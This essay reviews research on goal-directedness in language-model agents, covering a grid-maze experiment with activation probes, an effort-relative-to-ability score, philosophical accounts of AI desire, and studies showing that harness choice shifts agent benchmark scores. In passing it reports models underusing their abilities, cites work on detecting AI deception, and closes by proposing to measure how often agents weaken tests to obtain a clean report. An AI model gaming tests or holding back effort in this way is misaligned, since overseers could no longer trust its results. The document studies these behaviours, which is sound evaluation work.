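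An outcome that nobody intended may also guide a policy. Kenton and colleagues discuss a recommender system whose designers reward it for predicted clicks instead of actual ones, so that it won't push users towards extreme opinions. If the predictions are based on past users' behaviour, a change in how recommendations affect people's opinions changes the predictions, which in turn changes the policy. On this interpretation, the system influences its users' opinions in a goal-directed way, even though its designers chose the reward to prevent this.

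## A grid-world experiment on a language-model agent

Researchers developed the formal tests of agency mostly on mice in mazes, thermostats and small programs. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) put a language model, GPT-OSS-20B, in a similar maze. They compared its moves with the best possible ones, then looked for signs of a goal in its internal activity. They could inspect that activity because OpenAI has released the model, which is fairly small, for anyone to download.

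### The task

At each step, the model received a text grid with # for a wall, A for the agent and G for the goal. The instructions were to get from A to G in as few steps as possible. The model could write reasoning first, and then had to output UP, DOWN, LEFT or RIGHT. The harness moved the A and drew the new grid for the next call.

Each grid had 7, 9, 11, 13 or 15 cells a side and one of six obstacle densities, from an open floor to a maze without loops. Arghal and colleagues generated ten grids for each combination of size and density and ran the agent ten times on each grid, for a total of 3,000 runs. A run ended when the agent reached G or had taken 1.5 times as many steps as the shortest path.

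A standard path-finding algorithm computed the optimal policy used for comparison. A move counted as accurate if it began a shortest route from the agent's current position, so one wrong move didn't make later moves count as wrong.

The agent could always see the whole grid. Arghal and colleagues had tried hiding the distant squares, but the model then walked into walls, headed for dead ends it had already seen and almost never mentioned its earlier moves in its reasoning. GPT-5.1-Thinking, a much stronger model, also moved back and forth and went into known dead ends. Because such failures make it hard to tell a lack of ability from a lack of goal-directedness, the researchers used only fully visible grids. But this also meant the agent could do the task without keeping a goal in memory between steps, because the harness displayed the G again at every step.

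### What the agent did

The agent's accuracy fell as the grids became larger and more crowded. On average, 97.3% of its moves were optimal on the smallest grids and 78.7% on the largest. Every move was optimal on open floors, compared with about two-thirds in full mazes.

Arghal and colleagues then changed the grids without changing their difficulty, by reflecting them, rotating them by 90 degrees, exchanging rows and columns, or swapping the start with the goal. None of these changes made a significant difference to success or accuracy across 300 pairs of grids. An agent that had only learned to head for the bottom right corner would have done much worse after a rotation. The test could have missed a small bias, but the result is good evidence that the agent's moves depend on where the G is.

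In another set of grids, a locked door blocked the way and the agent had to fetch a key first. It succeeded in every run, and 98.7% of its moves were optimal. Fetching the key meant moving away from G, so a rule like "always reduce the distance to G" would have failed.

The key also attracted the agent when it was useless. With the door removed, the agent still picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its non-optimal moves were towards the key. The 75% is less serious than it sounds, because fewer than 3% of all moves were non-optimal, and some of those would lead towards the key by chance. In a third kind of grid, two routes were equally short and a useless key lay on one of them. The agent picked it up in 67.3% of runs, whereas an indifferent agent would presumably do so in about half. It reached the goal in 71.4% of these runs, compared with 75.5% on the same grids without a key, but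 this difference could easily be due to chance.

Arghal and colleagues suggest that the model had learned in training to associate keys with progress in games, and that the task in the prompt didn't always suppress this association. But the prompt may be partly responsible. The single prompt they print for all the key experiments explains that keys unlock doors and stresses that the agent must have the key to open one. An agent that read this and saw a key might fetch it even without experience of games. An evaluator could separate the two explanations by telling the agent that the key does nothing, or by calling it a stone.

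### Effort relative to ability

A mistake in a maze doesn't show how far an agent is directed towards the exit, because it may simply be bad at mazes. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, therefore measure goal-directedness relative to ability. They define it as a model's propensity to use its available resources and capabilities to achieve a given goal:

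```
GD = (actual result − random result) / (result at full ability − random result)
```

Suppose an agent has to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. Random choices give 15 cm on average, an agent that used all its measuring skill would reach 17.5 cm, and the actual agent reaches 16.5 cm. Its score is its gain over random choice divided by the gain its skill allows, which is 1.5/2.5, or 0.6. An agent with less measuring skill could build a lower tower and still score 1 if it used all the skill it had.

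Everitt and colleagues use subtasks to estimate how well the model would do if it used its full ability. They first ask the model only to find the height of one block. Each measurement is noisy, but the model may take any number of them. They record the errors in its height estimates and simulate how tall a tower it would build if it chose its blocks with errors of that size.

They used four main tasks, with three to five blocks each:

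- Information gathering: build the tallest two-block tower from noisy measurements.
- Cognitive effort: given the heights, state how to divide the blocks into two towers as equal as possible.
- Plan and execute: also build the two towers, while the software replaces a fifth of the actions with random ones and sometimes inserts an irrelevant passage from Wikipedia.
- Combined: do all of this without being given the heights.

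Everitt and colleagues tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025. Most didn't use their abilities fully. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest, but they seemed to fall a little short on the information-gathering and combined tasks. Every model took fewer measurements when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably measure them several times, and continued without doing so.

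The score differed from plain performance. GPT-4o was nearly perfect at building a specified tower but no better than the others when it also had to plan the tower, so its score was low. The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four tasks, which suggests that the score reflects a fairly stable trait of each model. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" helped somewhat but didn't bring it up to its full ability.

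Everitt and colleagues describe the gap as an unwillingness to use a capability. The calculation doesn't assume unwillingness. It only compares what a model achieves on separate tasks with what it achieves when those tasks are combined. They checked two other explanations for the gap and found that the models' reasoning nearly always showed the right general approach, and that longer contexts didn't account for the drop. But if a model also makes little effort on the subtasks, the estimate of its ability will be too low and its score too high.

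They also measure direction only towards the goal in the prompt. Developers may have trained these models to keep their answers short or finish promptly, which would discourage a tenth measurement. A low score could then mean the model is directed towards something else.

### What behaviour leaves open

Even an observer who knows an agent's goal can't always predict what it will do in new conditions. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) prove this for agents that maximise utility according to an internal model of the world. They assume the model is correct about the effects of the agent's decisions in the conditions observed so far.

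One of their examples is a medical system that chooses between two treatments so as to maximise good outcomes. Two-fifths of the patients have healthy blood pressure. Patients who have healthy blood pressure and do well make up one-fifth of all patients under the first treatment and two-fifths under the second. Now suppose that another drug gives everybody healthy blood pressure. Nobody has seen how the other three-fifths respond to either treatment in that condition, so any number of them might do well:

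```
first treatment:   between 1/5 and 1/5 + 3/5 = 4/5
second treatment:  between 2/5 and 2/5 + 3/5 = 1
second − first:    between 2/5 − 4/5 = −0.4 and 1 − 1/5 = +0.8
```

The system's internal model could put the difference between the treatments anywhere in this range. One possible model favours the second treatment by 80% to 20%, and another favours the first by 80% to 40%. Both fit everything observed so far, and the system's goal is the same under both. If nine-tenths of patients had already had healthy blood pressure, only the remaining tenth would be uncertain, and an observer could more often rule out one of the treatments.

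The proof assumes that an agent's utility is known and its beliefs are uncertain. Inferring the goal as well is harder. An agent that takes a wrong turn in a maze may have misread a wall while heading for G, or it may be heading for the key.

Rajcic and Søgaard add a difficulty that arises with more than one agent. If two mice compete for a piece of cheese and one moves away from it, that mouse may have a poor sense of smell, or it may be bluffing to mislead the other. A measure that compares its moves with the shortest path to the cheese would lower its score in both cases. To model the bluff, an observer has to represent what each mouse expects the other to do, and the calculation quickly becomes unmanageable. This problem doesn't arise for the lone agent in the grid, but it would for an agent that negotiates a price for its user.

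### Looking inside the model

Arghal and colleagues therefore examined the model's activations, the numbers it computes at each layer for each position in the text. They trained a probe, a small separate network, to predict the contents of each grid square from these numbers. They took activations from the end of the prompt, just before the model began to reason, and again from the end of its reasoning.

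Before the agent reasoned, the probe identified about 70% of squares correctly, and 75.7% on 11 by 11 grids. A simpler probe that could only add up weighted activations identified 39.1% on those grids. The better probe found the goal square in 83% to 99% of cases, depending on the grid's size, and the agent's own square in 72% to 100%, but it also gave those labels to neighbouring squares. Even on the largest grids, its best guess at either position was less than two steps off on average. It identified walls less accurately. After the agent reasoned, the probe's accuracy across squares fell from 75% to 60%.

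Arghal and colleagues call the decoded grid a cognitive map and treat it as the agent's belief about its surroundings. If the agent believes that the goal is one square to the left of its true position, a move that is wrong on the real grid may be right on the agent's map. The researchers compared the agent's actual moves with the optimal moves on each decoded map.

| Cells per side | Moves optimal on the real grid | Moves optimal on the decoded map | Wrong moves that were optimal on the map |
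|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 97.3% | 90.1% | 48.3% |
| 9 | 95.2% | 88.2% | 42.4% |
| 11 | 84.1% | 77.3% | 74.2% |
| 13 | 79.4% | 78.5% | 64.5% |
| 15 | 78.7% | 78.5% | 60.1% |

Arghal and colleagues conclude from the last column that many failures came from an inaccurate map rather than a lack of goal-directedness. This is possible, but the evidence is weak. Where there are few walls, two of the four moves are often equally good, so a wrong move has a fair chance of being right on a slightly different map. Repeating the calculation with maps decoded from unrelated grids would show how much of the match is chance. The real grid also predicted the agent's moves at least as well as the decoded map at every size. The decoded map did better when they allowed several possible positions for the agent and the goal, but this also lets more moves count as optimal.

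Arghal and colleagues also looked for plans by training a decoder to predict the agent's next ten moves together. The best version got the first move right 41.5% of the time before reasoning and 66.5% after it, compared with 25% for a random guess among four moves. Before reasoning, it got the first five moves all right in 7.3% of cases, compared with about 0.1% for random guessing. Random guessing is easy to beat, however, because an agent in a corridor often repeats the same move. Longer sequences were easier to decode before reasoning than after it, so they suggest that reasoning shifts the model's activity from representing the surroundings and the longer route to representing the next move.

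A probe can find information that the model never uses. To test whether the model used the information, Arghal and colleagues prepared pairs of grids in which the position of the agent or the goal differed, so that no move was optimal on both. They copied activations from one run into the other and checked whether the model's move changed. Copying a single layer never changed the move in 456 attempts, but copying all the layers at the right positions in the text always changed it.

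The second result does not show that the model navigates by the map that the probe decoded. Replacing every layer's activations for the grid's characters is almost the same as showing the model the other grid, and replacing the activations just before the answer probably transfers a choice the model has already made. The model may not need the decoded map, since it can refer back to the grid in its context while it reasons. Arghal and colleagues accept that they have not established a causal link.

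Rajcic and Søgaard doubt that probes can find goals. Different systems may pursue the same goal through different internal processes, and part of what makes something a goal may lie outside the system. For example, a mouse that has learned to look for something yellow is looking for cheese, though nothing in its head is specifically about cheese. They also trained up to 1,000 small networks on one of two tasks and found that a classifier couldn't tell from a network's weights which task it had learned. This shows that a goal needn't be encoded the same way in every network. But Arghal and colleagues looked at activity within one model, where the encoding is much more likely to be consistent.

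### Whether a language model wants anything

Philosophers disagree about what would show that a language model has desires. Interpretationists, like Dennett, judge this by how well attributing a desire explains behaviour. *What does ChatGPT want?* (Goldstein and Lederman, 2025) is subtitled "An interpretationist guide". List also starts from Dennett's version of this view, although he expects many people to object that it makes agency depend on the observer. He points out that in economics, history and the law, we explain people's behaviour by their choices and aims, without inspecting their brains. By the interpretationist standard, it is reasonable to say that the grid agent wants to reach G, because that assumption predicts most of its moves and its detour to fetch the key.

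A rival explanation is that a language model only passes on what people have written. In *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, Lederman and Mahowald (2024) defend the idea that models are cultural technologies like photocopiers, whose new sentences inherit their meaning from human texts, but then raise a problem for it. A library can contain directions to the station without having any goals. But the grid agent's directions change with each new grid, which seems more like the work of a librarian, or at least a route planner.

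Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, argues for examining what happens inside an AI system. He contrasts two projects from the 1970s. Donald Davidson wanted to work out a person's beliefs and desires from behaviour alone, while David Lewis allowed the interpreter to use every physical fact about the person. Lewis's version was hardly practical because nobody has that much information about a brain, but researchers can record almost everything an AI system computes. Chalmers proposes a "thought log" that would list a system's goals and judgements as they occur. For a chess program, it might record the goal of winning, the judgement that a certain queen move will probably win, the goal of making that move, and then the move.

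Chalmers describes two kinds of evidence for what an internal state represents. The state may carry information about something, or the system may use it to produce behaviour directed at that thing. He thinks a probe supplies only the first kind, and that experimenters should also alter the state. In a study of a model trained on the board game Othello, researchers changed the activity that stood for a black tile so that it stood for a white one, and the model then made moves that suited the changed board. That result is stronger evidence than Arghal and colleagues obtained.

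The two sides overlap. One condition Chalmers considers for desiring something is acting in a way that would bring it about if one's beliefs were true, and an interpretationist could accept that condition. Goldstein and Levinstein use both kinds of evidence in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, where they examine whether models have internal representations and whether they have dispositions to act. They argue that language models meet key conditions of several theories of representation. But a model could meet those conditions and represent the position of G without wanting to reach it.

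### Why the experiment leaves intention undecided

The grid study supports a moderate claim about goal-directedness. On grids that the agent can see completely, its behaviour is organised around reaching the square that the prompt names as its goal. This holds from many starting points, after rotations, and when the agent first has to go elsewhere. The claim applies to the model and harness together, because the harness redraws the grid and repeats the task at every step. Arghal and colleagues tested only one model. Because the task was always to reach G, the study cannot show whether the agent would go there even when told to avoid it, which would mean that G itself attracted it.

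The internal evidence supports less. *The syntax and semantics of goals* (2026) describes having a goal as having a mental state that directs behaviour towards what is likely to achieve it. The probe found information about the goal square's location, but nobody has shown that this information directed the moves. Even if it did, it would be the sort of thing that beliefs are about. Chalmers stresses that the same content can belong to different attitudes. "The agent is at G" could be something a system believes, wants, predicts or supposes, and a probe for the content doesn't distinguish between these. He lists intention as a separate attitude, which would need its own evidence.

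The decoded plans don't settle the question of intention either. If the model's activity predicts three moves to the right, the model may have settled on that route, or it may only represent the likely continuation of the text. The agent's attraction to the useless key is also ambiguous. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) discusses a similar case, in which a dog whines at the door as if it needed to go out, and then plays in the garden. The dog may be trying to make its owner believe it needs to go out, or it may have learned that whining opens doors. The paper suggests watching what the dog does when the owner is plainly sceptical. If it keeps whining in the same way, that points to a learned habit. A comparable test for the grid agent would be to explain that the key is useless and see whether the agent still goes for the key.

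Bratman's idea of intention as a commitment suggests a different test. Suppose the agent starts along one of two equally short routes, and the harness then puts it back at the fork. If the agent had committed to the route it started on, it should tend to take that route again, even if a new choice would be equally likely to go either way. The prompt that Arghal and colleagues print for the basic task contains the current grid but no earlier moves, so an agent put back at the fork would receive the same text as before, with no record of the route it had taken.

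## Scoring the model and harness as one system

In the grid experiment, the agent could have kept to its route only if the harness had put its earlier moves into the next prompt. A different harness might therefore have changed the result of a test for commitment, even with the same model. The same problem arises in any test of an agent. Anthropic's January 2026 guide to such tests defines evaluating an agent as evaluating "the harness and the model working together".

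The guide also distinguishes the agent harness, which lets a model act, from the evaluation harness, which supplies tasks, records runs and grades outcomes. If someone used the auth.ts run as a test, the loop that called the model would belong to the agent. The evaluation harness would supply the request to fix the tests and check at the end that they pass.

A score therefore measures how well one combination of model and harness met an external standard. Determining how much of the score is due to the model is a separate problem, and experiments on it also bear on where a goal could be located.

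### A harness applied to a model

*When Agents Fail* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, Shanghai AI Laboratory, 2026) represents an agent as H[M], a harness H applied to a model M. The harness has six interfaces, which closely follow the six parts that Guo and colleagues listed.

| Interface | What it does | In the auth.ts run |
|---|---|---|
| Observe | Turns raw feedback into something the model can use | Passes on the report of three failures |
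| Context | Selects and formats the model's input | Combines the request, the tool list and the report |
| Control | Handles further calls, retries and stopping | Calls the model until an output has no tool request |
| Act | Turns the model's proposals into operations | Edits the file |
| Update | Stores records between steps | Keeps the contents of auth.ts for the next call |
| Govern | Enforces permissions, budgets and checks | Allows or rejects the edit |

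At step t, the environment produces a raw signal x<sub>t</sub>, and μ<sub>t</sub> is what the harness has stored so far. The harness produces an observation o<sub>t</sub> and a context c<sub>t</sub>, and the model produces an output y<sub>t</sub>:

```
o_t = Observe(x_t, μ_t)
c_t = Context(g, observations so far, μ_t)
y_t ~ M( · | c_t)
```

The last line means that the model draws its output from a probability distribution that depends only on the context. The output is a proposal, and the harness may then carry out one action, several or none.

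The task's goal, g, appears once, as an input to Context. The environment and the criteria for success are outside the harness. H[M] therefore requires less than the stability formula from a different group, also named Zhang and colleagues, which can't be applied without a set of goal-consistent states. H[M] is the same agent whatever g is, and a grader can use a criterion that differs from g.

However, whether the goal comes from outside depends on where one draws the system's boundary. In *Position*, Gorinova, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2026) describe NS2, a system they built at the software company Tessl. One agent in it splits a feature request into smaller issues, other agents write the code for each issue, and reviewing agents help decide whether the work goes forward. The text of an issue is the goal g that a coding agent receives from outside, but it is an intermediate product of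 NS2 as a whole.

### Four harnesses and four models

Zhang and colleagues in Shanghai used this framework to run a crossed experiment, varying the model and the harness independently. The harnesses were OpenAI's Codex CLI, LangChain's DeepAgents, OpenCode and Pi CLI. The models, all from Chinese companies, were DeepSeek V4 Flash Preview, MiniMax M3, Kimi K2.7 and Qwen3.6-35B-A3B.

Six benchmarks covered programming, command-line work, requests to simulated services, long series of changes to application data, office work over several simulated days, and producing finished files. The DeepSeek model can't process images, so it ran on only four of the benchmarks. Each system attempted each task four times. Including two fixed reference systems and some stress tests, there were 52,168 runs. All systems had the same permissions, budgets and termination conditions on a given task, but each harness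 kept its own prompts, context management and loop.

Two of the benchmarks show how much scores can depend on the pairing of model and harness. SWE-bench-45 has 45 repairs to real Python projects, each of which should take an experienced developer at least an hour. LOCA-Bench has 75 tasks in which the agent must bring application data into an exact target state while keeping track of a very long context. The numbers are the percentage of attempts that succeeded.

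| Benchmark and model | DeepAgents | OpenCode | Pi CLI | Codex CLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench-45: DeepSeek | 31.1 | 32.2 | 35.6 | 36.1 |
| SWE-bench-45: MiniMax | 31.1 | 62.8 | 52.2 | 30.6 |
| SWE-bench-45: Kimi | 15.6 | 48.9 | 42.2 | 10.6 |
| SWE-bench-45: Qwen | 15.0 | 22.2 | 25.0 | 26.7 |
| LOCA-Bench: DeepSeek | 20.7 | 31.0 | 29.0 | 50.7 |
| LOCA-Bench: MiniMax | 24.0 | 21.0 | 12.7 | 87.0 |
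| LOCA-Bench: Kimi | 8.3 | 27.7 | 34.3 | 54.0 |
| LOCA-Bench: Qwen | 8.7 | 21.0 | 15.0 | 36.3 |

On LOCA-Bench, MiniMax succeeded in 261 of 300 attempts with Codex CLI and in 38 with Pi CLI. Its score with Codex CLI was 87.0, compared with 76.0 for OpenAI's own GPT-5.5 in the same harness. Codex CLI's advantage depended on the benchmark and the model. All four models got their best LOCA-Bench results with it, but MiniMax and Kimi got their worst results with it on SWE-bench-45, even though OpenAI built it for programming.

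Changing the harness also reverses the order of two models on SWE-bench-45. With Codex CLI, DeepSeek succeeded in 65 of 180 attempts and MiniMax in 55. With OpenCode, DeepSeek succeeded in 58 and MiniMax in 113, almost twice as many. A team that started with DeepSeek and Codex CLI would do worse if it changed only the model or only the harness, but much better if it changed both, so the gain can't be credited to either change alone.

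The harness mattered much less on VitaBench, the benchmark of simulated services, where MiniMax's averages ranged only from 45.1 to 51.0 across harnesses. For these tasks the experimenters switched off the harnesses' own tools, so agents could act only through the benchmark's interfaces. This may have removed much of what normally distinguishes one harness from another.

### Runs that finish properly and fail

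Zhang and colleagues in Shanghai also recorded whether each run was a valid completion, meaning that it ended normally and left something the evaluator could grade, whether right or wrong. Across thousands of runs, this shows how often a run ended without succeeding. Kimi's results with the four harnesses on ClawMark, the benchmark of office work, were as follows.

| Harness | Valid completions | Average score (0–100) |
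|---|---|---|
| OpenCode | 88.0% | 70.4 |
| DeepAgents | 53.3% | 58.7 |
| Codex CLI | 100% | 12.0 |
| Pi CLI | 99.3% | 11.9 |

With Codex CLI, all 400 of Kimi's attempts ended normally, but Kimi completed hardly any of the work. The runs used few tokens (the units of text that models process), so they probably stopped early. An audit found that failures to turn stated intentions into tool requests explain little of the low score. If "goal" meant only a stopping condition, as in Willison's gloss, this system would have achieved its goal in every attempt.

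With DeepAgents, nearly half the attempts ended irregularly, but the average was almost five times as high. The experimenters allowed 30 minutes for each turn. When time ran out, they stopped the agent, graded the state of the simulated services and moved on to the next working day, so whatever the agent had done by then still counted.

The opposite happened on AgentSkillOS, where the agent has to hand in finished files. MiniMax with Codex CLI averaged about 95 on its valid completions, but only slightly more than a third of its attempts were valid, so its overall score was 36.4.

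A joint measure gives each attempt its task score if the run was a valid completion and zero if it wasn't. This can change a ranking. On SWE-bench-45, MiniMax succeeded in 56 attempts with DeepAgents and 55 with Codex CLI, but ten of the 56 weren't valid completions, so the joint count is 46 for DeepAgents and 55 for Codex CLI. A company that accepts repairs automatically would need the joint count, while a researcher who wants to know whether the system can find the repair might prefer to count all 56.

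Valid completion also depends on how the model and harness are paired. The study estimates each pair's completion rate from the model's average and the harness's average, and calls the difference between the actual and estimated rates the interaction residual. Kimi with Codex CLI was 17.6 percentage points below the estimate on SWE-bench-45 and 14.4 points above it on LOCA-Bench. Such differences can cancel out in an average over all the benchmarks.

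### Whether the harness matters more than the model

In May 2026, Zhang and colleagues at Tulane University went further, arguing that for long tasks and closely matched models, performance often varies at least as much with the harness as with the model. They tested three models on 100 programming tasks with three harnesses: a minimal one, an improved one with retries and a compressed context, and a full one that checks the work at every step.

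| Harness | GLM-5.1 | GPT-5.4 | Kimi K2.6 | Variance across models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal | 52.5 | 55.0 | 52.0 | 1.72 |
| Improved | 56.5 | 58.5 | 59.0 | 1.17 |
| Full | 65.5 | 63.5 | 60.5 | 4.22 |
| Variance across harnesses | 29.56 | 12.17 | 13.72 | |

The variances across harnesses average 18.48 and those across models average 2.37, a ratio of 7.8. But this ratio depends heavily on what the experimenters chose to compare. They picked models that a public leaderboard placed close together, and they designed the harnesses to be very different from each other. They don't claim that the ratio is universal.

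The same calculation on the Shanghai averages gives a different answer for each benchmark. On LOCA-Bench, the variance across harnesses is 2.8 times the variance across models. On SWE-bench-45 the two are about equal, and on VitaBench the variance across models is seven times as large. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B is much weaker than the other models on VitaBench, and the Tulane group's claim covers only comparable models. Without Qwen, the models there still vary about 1.6 times as much as the harnesses. The claim is about what "often" happens, so this case doesn't refute it, but an evaluator can't use it to predict whether the model or the harness will matter more on the next benchmark.

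The Tulane group also relies on public leaderboards, where one model's scores can differ widely between harnesses. They report that Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 68% in one harness and 34% in another on a small programming benchmark in the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, an academic project that runs models in several harnesses. Gorinova and colleagues list nine entries for Claude Opus 4.6 on Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, with scores from 58.0% to 79.8%. The lowest score is with Claude Code, the model developer's own harness. These results show that large gaps occur, but they are weaker evidence of how common such gaps are, because teams put different amounts of effort into building and tuning their harnesses.

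Vats and Golev (2026), in *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, found much smaller gaps in success. They ran Qwen 3.6 Plus and MiniMax M2.5 with three open-source harnesses on 50 command-line tasks. For each model, pass rates differed by 0 to 8 percentage points between any two harnesses. Each task is worth two points, and the 95% interval for the largest gap runs from 0 to 18 points, so the results are compatible with no effect or a fairly large one. They also gave all three harnesses largely the same standing instructions, while the Shanghai experiment kept each harness's own, which may explain part of the disagreement.

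They did find that the harness OpenCode used about 40 times as many tokens per solved task as another harness, Goose, although it took only slightly more turns. The size of this ratio is doubtful, however. With Qwen, Goose's reported total comes to roughly 750 tokens per turn, which is hard to reconcile with a harness that sends standing instructions, a list of tools and the earlier steps at every call. Goose's counter may therefore leave out repeated text. Vats and Golev mention differences in accounting as one possible cause of the gap.

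In *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (October 2026), Hardy, Azam and colleagues examined how far such rankings can be trusted, using more than 30,000 runs, most of them from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard. They define reliability as the share of variation in measured standing that reflects lasting differences between the things being ranked. A ranking with a reliability of 1 would hold up under new test conditions, while one with a reliability near 0 would mostly result from the particular set-up.

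Across nine benchmarks, the reliability of rankings of complete systems was between 0.935 and 0.994. For rankings of the models alone, it was between 0.148 and 0.841. The reason is visible in their formula, where M stands for models, I for tasks and A for harnesses, n is the number of tasks or harnesses, and e is the remaining variation:

```
reliability = σ²_M / ( σ²_M + σ²_IM / n_I + σ²_MA / n_A + σ²_e / (n_I × n_A) )
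```

σ²<sub>MA</sub> is the variation that comes from some models suiting some harnesses better than others. If it is as large as σ²<sub>M</sub> and the benchmark uses two harnesses, the reliability can't exceed 1/(1 + 1/2), or 0.67, however many tasks the benchmark includes. With eight harnesses the limit would be 0.89. In the actual data, adding infinitely many similar tasks would have raised reliability by less than 0.1.

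Hardy and colleagues find about even odds on whether harnesses or models vary more in their overall effect. Their analysis also suggests, with 84% probability, that changing the harness affects which tasks a system solves more than changing the model does. But the data are thin. On the benchmark where Claude Sonnet 4.5 lost half its score, they have 24 models but only 26 model-harness pairs, so hardly any model ran in both harnesses.

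The general claim that harnesses matter more is therefore unproven, but the crossed experiment and the reliability study both strongly support the narrower claim that a score can't be credited to a model without knowing the harness.

### A benchmark that a script can pass

In an extreme case, the harness leaves the model almost nothing to do. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (Zhang, Motaali and colleagues, 2026) examines ComtradeBench, where an agent must fetch trade records page by page, handle service faults, remove duplicates and submit the result. Two agents built on leading models each scored 97.5, while a script with no language model scored 96.8.

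The harness handled retries, paging, deduplication and submission, so the models only filled in templates. The grader made this worse because it checked the form of the submission and never compared the records with the correct ones. A set of invented records got the same score as the real set.

The researchers then gave all these decisions to the model and graded the records against the truth. Eight models that had been indistinguishable now scored from 0.974 for Claude Fable 5 down to 0 for two older open models. Neither change was enough alone. With the old harness, a better grader still gave every model the same score, and with the old grader, real failures were hard to see. The zeros may partly reflect trouble copying out a long list of records, which the model now also had to do.

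Zhang and colleagues in Madrid conclude from this that a score can be evidence about a model only if the model controls the decisions that the benchmark is meant to measure. If the harness controls some of them, evaluators can hand those decisions to the model or describe the score as a property of the whole system. This condition is stricter than the test for whether "the model decides" because it requires the steps that determine the score to depend on the model's output, rather than just some executed step.

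### Two ARC-AGI-3 scores for one model

On 3 September 2026, ARC Prize, the organisation behind the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark, published two scores for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The benchmark consists of small games that the agent has to figure out by exploring. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports a score of 62.7% with its Standard harness, at a cost of $26,000. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that the same model scored 99.9% for $18,817 with a second harness, the Provider Adapter.

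The harnesses differ in what they carry from one call to the next. According to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard*, the Standard harness keeps notes that the model selects. The Provider Adapter preserves the model's reasoning state and compacts long conversations so that the model can reuse earlier work. OpenAI had argued for preserving reasoning and compacting conversations in July. Its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a game in which no leading model on the leaderboard got past the first level, but GPT-5.6 Sol, running in OpenAI's harness, solved all six.

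Astra's 62.7% score was at maximum reasoning effort and its 99.9% score was at a lower setting, so the gain didn't come from more reasoning at each step. TNW adds that Astra still scored 96.7% in the Provider Adapter with reasoning effort set to none.

The same model is therefore part of two systems, and neither score is the model's true score. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, nevertheless credits the 99.9% to Astra without qualification in its opening summary. Many people then compared it with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which came from the Standard harness. TNW made the same comparison, then corrected it under a headline that overstates the harness's effect. In the Standard harness, the score rose from 7.8% with Sol to 62.7% with Astra, so those 55 points did not come from a change of harness. Moving Astra to the Provider Adapter added another 37.

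ARC-AGI-3 is also unusual in testing "goal-setting", one of its four target abilities, which ARC Prize describes as identifying target states from sparse rewards. In the notation of H[M], g is therefore little more than an instruction to play, and the system has to work out what counts as winning and then retain what it has learned. In the Standard harness, a discovery such as "the door opens when the colours match" is kept only if the model has written it in its notes. In the Provider Adapter, it may be kept in the preserved reasoning, which Willison calls opaque. Whether the system still has an inferred goal at its next move can therefore depend on the harness.

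### When to fix, vary or disclose the harness

Someone choosing a product doesn't need to separate the model from the harness, because they will use both. They should test the exact combination on their own kind of task and look at more than the pass rate. Vats and Golev recommend also reporting tokens per solved task, turns in which nothing happens and the ways runs fail.

A team that already has a harness and wants to choose a model for it should keep the harness fixed. The resulting ranking will be valid for that harness, but the table for SWE-bench-45 shows why it may not be valid for another. A fixed harness can also favor some models. Gorinova and colleagues point out that developers may have trained a model with particular conventions for using tools, so that it fits one harness better than another.

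A claim about a model in general requires testing it in several harnesses. Zhang and colleagues at Tulane suggest testing at least two models and two harnesses in every combination, keeping the tasks, budgets and grader unchanged, and counting how often the order of the models reverses. This is expensive, but evaluators could pay for more harnesses by running fewer tasks. Hardy and colleagues estimate that the full set of nine benchmarks costs over $47,000 to run, while about 14 tasks from each would rank models reasonably reliably for $8,144.

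Disclosure is useful in all these cases. The Tulane group proposes a "harness card" that covers seven layers, including tools, context rules, retries and the points where a human must approve an action. Gorinova and colleagues would also require each leaderboard submission to vary at least one thing other than the model. This matters because disclosure alone doesn't make two scores comparable. If two cards differ in five layers, a reader can't tell which difference produced the gap in scores.

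Even a complete card for the agent leaves out the computing resources of the test environment. Gorinova and colleagues cite an analysis of more than 200,000 runs in which these resources changed the pass rate, although the model and harness stayed the same.

### Why a joint score identifies no bearer of a goal

The score belongs to H[M] and measures how well the outcome fits the grader's criterion. An outcome can fit without a goal inside the system, so a high score doesn't show that H[M] has one. The ComtradeBench script, for example, scored 96.8 by following its programmer's rules. A low score doesn't show that a goal is missing either, as the patients who spilled their water illustrate.

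Dividing the credit for a score between the parts also can't show which part has the goal. The rise from 65 to 113 successes on SWE-bench-45 required both MiniMax and OpenCode, so asking which one produced it makes no more sense than asking which of two required keys opened a safe. Even where credit can be assigned, contributing to success is different from having the goal. A clearer error message may add ten points to a score, but that doesn't mean the message has the goal of passing the tests.

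An agent's persistence can depend on its harness, even though persistence looks like better evidence of a goal and Chiappetta and Mahari's test gives points for it. Among the failed runs with Goose, Vats and Golev put 20 of Qwen's 50 runs, and 15 of MiniMax's, in a category that they interpret as stopping when stuck. With OpenHands-SDK, a harness that has its own retries and verification steps, the numbers were 3 and 1, and more runs continued to a wrong answer or to the turn limit. An evaluator might therefore call both models easily discouraged after seeing only the Goose runs, or stubborn after seeing only the OpenHands-SDK runs.

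A crossed experiment could still help locate a tendency if it measured the direction of behaviour instead of success. The direction should be one that nobody requested, because a requested one is already in g. A good candidate is weakening tests to get a clean report. Evaluators could give several models the same tasks in several harnesses and count how often each model-harness pair weakens a test when repairing the program would be harder.

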